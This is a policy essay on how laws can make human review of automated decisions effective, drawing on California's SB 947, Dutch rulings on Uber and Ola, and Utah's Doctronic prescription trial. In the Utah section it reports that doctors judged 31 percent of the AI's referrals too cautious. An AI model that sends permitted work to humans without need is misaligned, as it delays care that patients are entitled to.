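Wilson Turner Kosmo's *September 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) describes the reviewer's duties under SB 7. The quoted veto message didn't object to those duties, but legislators weakened them between June and September 2026. They responded to the veto by narrowing the notices and the banned uses, which did little harm to the review. They later removed the requirement for independent evidence, the part of the review most likely to catch a mistake.

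Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had argued that the June version covered low-risk uses and would burden even the smallest employers. Legislators could have met that objection by exempting minor discipline and keeping the independent investigation for dismissals.

### How a Dutch court judged Uber's reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what makes a dismissal more than automated when it ruled in GDPR cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said members of a specialist team had investigated and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this.

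The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. The company had not established what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and the drivers had not had a chance to talk to them. The deactivations therefore fell under Article 22, and Uber had to explain them. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying.

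In the Ola case, the court applied the same rules to software that gave drivers fraud scores and earnings profiles, and deducted money for rides it classified as invalid. Ola also had to explain how these systems affected drivers.

Uber's process might have satisfied SB 947, because an employee who compared a fraud flag with the trip records behind it would be using "data that was collected or used" to produce the output. The Dutch court asked whether the person had made a real assessment. SB 947 instead requires the person to find support for the software's conclusion, and someone looking for support is less likely to notice a mistake.

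Another reason the Californian law would not have protected these drivers is that its final version covers only employees, and California treats most ride-hailing drivers as contractors under a measure that voters approved in 2020. The June version covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts, and Uber and Lyft opposed it. By contrast, a 2024 EU directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

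### Whether reviewing dismissals is worth the cost

Suppose a wrongly dismissed employee loses $20,000, and reviewing each dismissal takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour. If reviewers catch half of the mistakes and overturn very few correct decisions, review saves more than it costs when more than 1.2 percent of the software's dismissals are wrong.

There are no good figures for the actual error rate. Supporters of SB 947 cited a 2025 survey by the company ResumeBuilder in which 60 percent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input. Even if the survey is accurate, it doesn't measure how often the AI made mistakes. The committee's analysis describes cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost some drivers their bonuses. A person can easily find such errors by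 watching the video or asking the driver, so independent review has a good chance of catching them.

If a mistaken written warning costs the employee $200, the same two-hour review would cost more than it saves, whatever the error rate. A five-minute check costing $5 would be worthwhile if more than 5 percent of warnings were wrong. SB 947 applies the same rule to minor discipline and dismissals, which may be one reason the review it requires ended up so light.

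The law also treats software more strictly than managers. Most California employees work "at will", so an employer can usually dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. A manager acting on a hunch needs no corroboration. An employer could therefore avoid the review by letting managers decide on less evidence than the software used.

### Which workers the laws protect

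The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026), but the law does very little to create or preserve jobs for reviewers. Even at two hours each, reviewing 10,000 dismissals a year takes 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time jobs. Anyone may do the reviews, and the law doesn't stop an employer from replacing staff with software. It mainly protects the workers whom the decisions affect, so by the separation tests it is largely a safeguard.

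The law doesn't apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it and provides its own protection from algorithmic management, along with terms on pay and working conditions. An employer that wants to avoid the state's rules therefore has to negotiate with a union, which may be able to obtain a stronger review than the law requires.

The insurance laws protect patients, but they also reserve a modest amount of work for clinicians. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each of the 3.2 million refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2023, that would occupy about 320 people full time. At Cigna's speed, it would take less than one full-time job. Reviewing all 50 million requests at ten minutes each would occupy about 5,000 people, so a legislature mainly interested in clinicians' jobs would have required review of approvals too.

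Doctors' organisations promoted both West Coast laws. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024). The Washington State Medical Association developed SB 5395 with the state's hospital association and a surgeons' group, as WSMA (2026) reports. The California association's president said in a California State Senate press release that AI "should never replace the expertise and compassion of a trained physician".

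Most of these organisations' members request treatment rather than review requests for insurers, so they gain more from being paid for approved treatments than from any reviewing jobs the laws protect. Their patients also gain when the treatment is necessary. The insurance laws require a licensed person for each refusal, whereas AB 1979 asks clinics only to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. Requiring a licensed person makes sense when the question is whether a patient needs an operation, but less so when the software has matched the wrong billing code, which a trained clerk could correct more cheaply by approving the request.

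## How to write a requirement that does its work

Once lawmakers decide that human review is justified, they have to specify which decisions the rule covers, when the review happens, how many cases are reviewed, who reviews them, and what the reviewer can see and change.

### The drafting choices

A benefits agency that uses software to decide whose payments to stop can escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign them. It is safer for the rule to list the consequences that trigger review, such as stopping a payment or demanding repayment, and to apply whenever the software's output usually settles the matter. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (2025) set a condition of this kind in an August letter about software that flags people as risks. Under that condition, a flag may have significant consequences for someone only after meaningful human intervention. The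 agency's software could still sort the files, but a person would have to act before anyone lost money. Decisions with minor consequences can stay outside the rule.

A person should review the decision before it takes effect if the loss is hard to reverse or many people will never appeal. Otherwise, the agency can keep paying until the deadline for an appeal has passed and review only the cases that people contest. In that case, it should have to show that its notice arrived.

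Reviewers who must check every case may not have time to do it well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and studied how people experience the work, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

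The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewing only a sample of decisions usually finds errors after the harm and doesn't protect people outside the sample. A rule for selective review should therefore send the uncertain and most harmful decisions to a person before they take effect, add a random share of the rest, and give everyone a right to appeal. Without the random share, nobody would discover errors in decisions the software is confident about.

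The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) contains a useful question for choosing reviewers: could they make the decision without the algorithm? An agency could test this by giving candidates old files with known answers. A rule needs to require a professional licence only if the decision takes that training. Where nobody understands both the cases and the software, the regulator suggests using a team. The regulator has since developed the consultation into guidelines, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

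Showing reviewers an explanation of the output, as lawmakers often want, can make their decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their accuracy fell significantly when they saw wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations. Reviewers have more use for the original records and a way to contact the person affected. The Dutch regulator gives the example of software that marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, when a reviewer could quickly see that the worker had been at the dentist.

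Reviewers also need more choices than yes or no. They should be able to correct the data, ask for more information and reach a result the software didn't offer. In another of the regulator's examples, a manager notices that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to change the alert in the system.

### Four conditions that an inspector can check

Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold, which Faas and colleagues call causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The clauses and checks below are one way to write these conditions into law.

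| Condition | What it means | Clause | What an inspector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can affect the outcome | The reviewer can change, delay or cancel a decision without anyone's approval | Has a reviewer reverse a test case, and sees whether the payment continues |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer knows enough to recognise a problem | The reviewer can open the original records, contact the person, and has passed a test on files with known answers | Watches a reviewer work through a file, and reads the test results |
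| Self-control | The reviewer is in charge of their own actions, and not exhausted, for example | Daily caseloads and unbroken hours of review stay below limits set in a timed trial | Compares the system's logs with the limits |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to do the job properly | Pay, promotion and contract renewal don't depend on how many decisions the reviewer approves or overrides | Reads contracts, bonus schemes and managers' instructions |

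EDPS lists "agency" instead of self-control, meaning that the reviewer must be able to override the system in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. A handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. An inspector who read only the formal rules would have found that the advisers had causal power, so inspections should include confidential interviews.

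Inspectors can't observe reviewers' intentions directly, but they can check whether reviewers have reasons to do the job badly. The Dutch regulator gives the hypothetical example of an intermediary that handles insurance claims and tells its reviewers not to decide for the policyholder too often. Even skilled, well-rested reviewers would then have instructions that conflict with their task.

The organisation should have to prove compliance, which means keeping records. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax office, reported that when the Dutch regulator examined how it selects people for checks, one of the regulator's concerns was that meaningful human intervention was sometimes missing or that the office hadn't been able to demonstrate it. Without records, an outsider can't tell whether meaningful intervention took place.

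### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

A reviewer can satisfy all these clauses and still miss errors, so the rule should also require measurements of results.

Time per case is the easiest measure of human review to collect. It can expose reviews as short as Cigna's, but a logged time of ten minutes proves little, because the reviewer may have left the file open.

Override rates are also easy to collect and easy to misread. An external audit of VioGén, the Spanish software that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases, the EDPS reports. If the software errs in 5 percent of cases, the police may have caught every mistake or none. The Dutch regulator treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation, and it can't be much more than that. An inspector can use a sudden drop in the rate, or a reviewer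 who never overrides anything, to decide where to look.

An agency can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security already does this with software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they caught them. For automated decisions, the Dutch regulator proposes the same method, which it calls "mystery shopping". The agency adds false data or wrong outputs to the ordinary workload, and if a reviewer approves one, the agency cancels it before it affects anyone.

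To distinguish a reviewer who catches 50 percent of errors from one who catches 80 percent, an agency can plant some errors and set a pass mark between the two rates.

| Planted errors | Catches needed to pass | Chance that the 50% reviewer passes | Chance that the 80% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 30 | 20 | 5% | 3% |

Ten planted errors are too few to judge a reviewer fairly, while 30 bring both risks down to 5 percent or less. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each file sees about 5,800 files in 60 working days, so 30 planted errors would be about one file in 190. Spreading 30 errors across a team would give a rough measure of the team as a whole but wouldn't identify its weak reviewers.

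Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are cruder, the agency will overestimate how often reviewers catch real errors, and if reviewers learn to recognise them, the test will measure that skill instead. Planted errors also don't measure how often reviewers wrongly override correct outputs. To tell the 1 percent rate in the earlier benefits example from the 0.2 percent rate with similar confidence, the agency needs about 1,000 correct outputs.

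In a blind second review, another person decides a random sample of the same cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision, and a senior colleague settles disagreements. The EDPS calls the use of two people the "four-eyes principle" and notes that working independently keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. Blind review also covers the errors that actually occur, which planted errors may not. It costs at least twice as much per case, so it suits a sample better than the whole workload.

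### Quotas, speed targets and penalties

Each of these measures stops working if it becomes a target. Suppose the software gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong, and a regulator who suspects rubber-stamping requires reviewers to override 5 percent of outputs. Reviewers must then change 500 decisions, so even if they caught every error, they would have to overturn 300 correct decisions to meet the quota. An upper limit of 1 percent would cause the opposite problem, leaving at least 100 errors in place.

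Speed targets remove the time the rule was meant to secure. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where they differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. A minimum time per case is better than a maximum, but reviewers can meet it by waiting. It is safest to use time records to set staffing levels from a trial and to investigate outliers.

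Penalties for individual reviewers can distort their judgement too. A reviewer who thinks an output is probably wrong has to weigh the penalty for overriding a right output, A, against the penalty for approving a wrong one, B. If q is the chance that the output is wrong, it is in the reviewer's interest to override only when

q > A ÷ (A + B)

If managers punish a mistaken override nine times as heavily as a missed error, a self-interested reviewer will override only when at least 90 percent sure the automated decision is wrong. If both mistakes harm claimants equally, the right threshold is 50 percent. Making both penalties ten times larger doesn't change the reviewer's threshold, but it adds a reason to pass difficult cases to someone else or quit. The Dutch regulator concludes that organisations shouldn't punish reviewers for mistakes, though they should still check the quality of the work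 and may attach consequences to wrong decisions. It warns that even monitoring can discourage people from questioning the algorithm.

The penalty can fall on the company instead. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models why a penalty that a company promises in a contract may have an upper limit. As long as the software works well, customers can't tell whether a provider has capable human reviewers. A provider could prove its quality by promising to pay if a failure gets through. If a failure costs the customer $10,000 and the customer can prove it in court half the time, the promised payment must be at least $20,000 to cover the loss on average. But the payment can't exceed what the provider can afford or what courts are willing to enforce.

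Many courts refuse to enforce agreed penalties far above the actual loss. English courts have allowed higher penalties since 2015 if the clause protects a legitimate interest. In Bauer's model, they would count capable human oversight as such an interest only once they saw that promises to pay these penalties distinguish good providers from bad ones. But the promises can do that only if courts enforce them. Courts can therefore go on awarding only compensation for the actual loss, which is too little whenever failures are hard to prove.

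Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised this interest. Bauer also chose the model's values from legal sources instead of estimating them. The limit applies only to contracts. It doesn't restrict punishments for reviewers or fines that a legislature sets, so a statute could impose a fine above the actual loss on providers whose oversight fails.

### Withdrawing review as evidence arrives

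A rule can reduce human review in stages, much as California's permits for driverless trucks withdraw the safety driver. Under such a rule, people review every case at first, then samples, and finally only exceptions.

The numbers below continue the benefits example, in which careful reviewers break even when 1.2 percent of outputs are wrong. Independent staff decide what counts as an error, and they check the software's output as it was before any reviewer changed it.

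| Stage | What people review | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Every decision to stop a payment, in advance | A random check of 1,250 outputs finds no more than 8 errors |
| Samples | Uncertain decisions in advance, and a random 5 percent afterwards | A further 1,250 random outputs pass the same test |
| Exceptions | Cases the software can't classify, appeals, and a random 1 percent | The permission expires, or errors return |

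Eight errors in 1,250 is a rate of 0.64 percent. The limit has to be that strict because a sample can understate the true error rate by chance. With 8 errors or fewer, the agency can be about 95 percent sure that the true rate is below 1.2 percent. With 23 or more, it can be equally sure that the true rate is above 1.2 percent, and it should bring back full review. With 9 to 22, it needs a larger sample. The agency should also restart the process after a major change to the software, because the old results came from a different version.

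An expiry date can apply to either the duty to review decisions or the permission to work without reviewers. If the duty expires, a company that wants to be rid of its reviewers only has to wait, whereas a company whose permission expires has to produce evidence to renew it. The choice matters most when nobody collects any evidence, because review then ends under the first rule and resumes under the second.

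### Utah's prescription trial

Utah has tried such a scheme for medicine. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The permission lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, and the state can end it at any time.

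The agreement names its benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figures for them. Published accounts also differ on what to count. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients, while *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10 percent. Counting by class is safer, because an AI that does well with allergy pills may still do badly with blood thinners, but it takes longer. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so 250 in each would require 2,250 renewals. From January to September 2026, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which cites data published by the radio station KUER.

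Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. The AI referred the other 28 percent of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 percent of these referrals too cautious.

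The 91 percent is the more informative figure, because a second doctor who looks only at disagreements can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also rechecked the approvals and objected to 5 percent of them, the share that both doctors found appropriate would have been about 86 percent. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. The state has since started an independent review.

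A disagreement is not necessarily dangerous, though. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months in, and the disagreements reported to it carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". The state also did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The trial also raises the question of what a reviewer needs to see. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to require access to the patient's existing health records, and compares the information used in the trial with what ordinarily supports a renewal. This is the right comparison because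 a doctor who renews a prescription without looking at the record is no better informed than the software.

Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set thresholds, and neither of Doctronic's rates would have met them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000 before the company can move to monthly sample reviews.

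Stated thresholds are an improvement, but 250 cases are too few to justify much confidence. A system can pass with at most four disagreements, and one that doctors disagreed with 3 percent of the time would still pass about once in eight tries. A dangerous error that occurs in one renewal in 500 has a 61 percent chance of being absent from 250 cases and an 8 percent chance of being absent from 1,250. And if the company pays the reviewers, a required agreement rate of 98 percent works like an upper limit on overrides. Having independent doctors decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer would avoid that problem.

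The programme has grown anyway. By October 2026 it covered pilots by four companies, and two large health systems had joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### What the alternatives handle better

Human review of individual cases is one tool among several, and some problems call for another.

| Tool | What it handles better than case review | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
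| Liability | Makes the company look for the cheapest precaution that works | Victims must discover and prove the error, and the company must be able to pay |
| Testing before use | Finds common faults before they harm anyone | Misses rare cases and changes after launch |
| Audits | Reveal patterns across many cases, such as bias | Usually come after some harm |
| Appeal rights | Bring in facts that only the affected person knows | Don't help people who never learn of the decision or can't wait |
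| Limits on use | Prevent harm that nobody could detect or undo | Give up the software's benefits in the excluded cases |

Liability is well suited to losses that are large, visible and easy to trace. It works poorly when the law doesn't settle who pays. The Utah agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic, but TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about the company's accountability if errors injure patients. Bauer notes that Europe's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, will help some victims. It requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect when proof is excessively difficult.

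Testing a tool before use would meet Green's demand that agencies justify it before adopting it, if the test matches the task. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2 percent of the time. But renewing a prescription is a different task, and in the trial's first months doctors accepted 91 percent of the AI's recommendations at first review. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that also found limited evidence from before the launch and called for independent evaluation and public reporting of results.

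Limits on use are the least precise safeguard but often the easiest to enforce. Doctronic's AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug, and the company excluded all injectable medicines. A pharmacist can check a list of permitted drugs in seconds, and these limits protect patients even if every reviewing doctor is careless. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal back to one. Both can notice things that the AI and a doctor reading its notes would miss, such as when a patient looks unwell at the counter.
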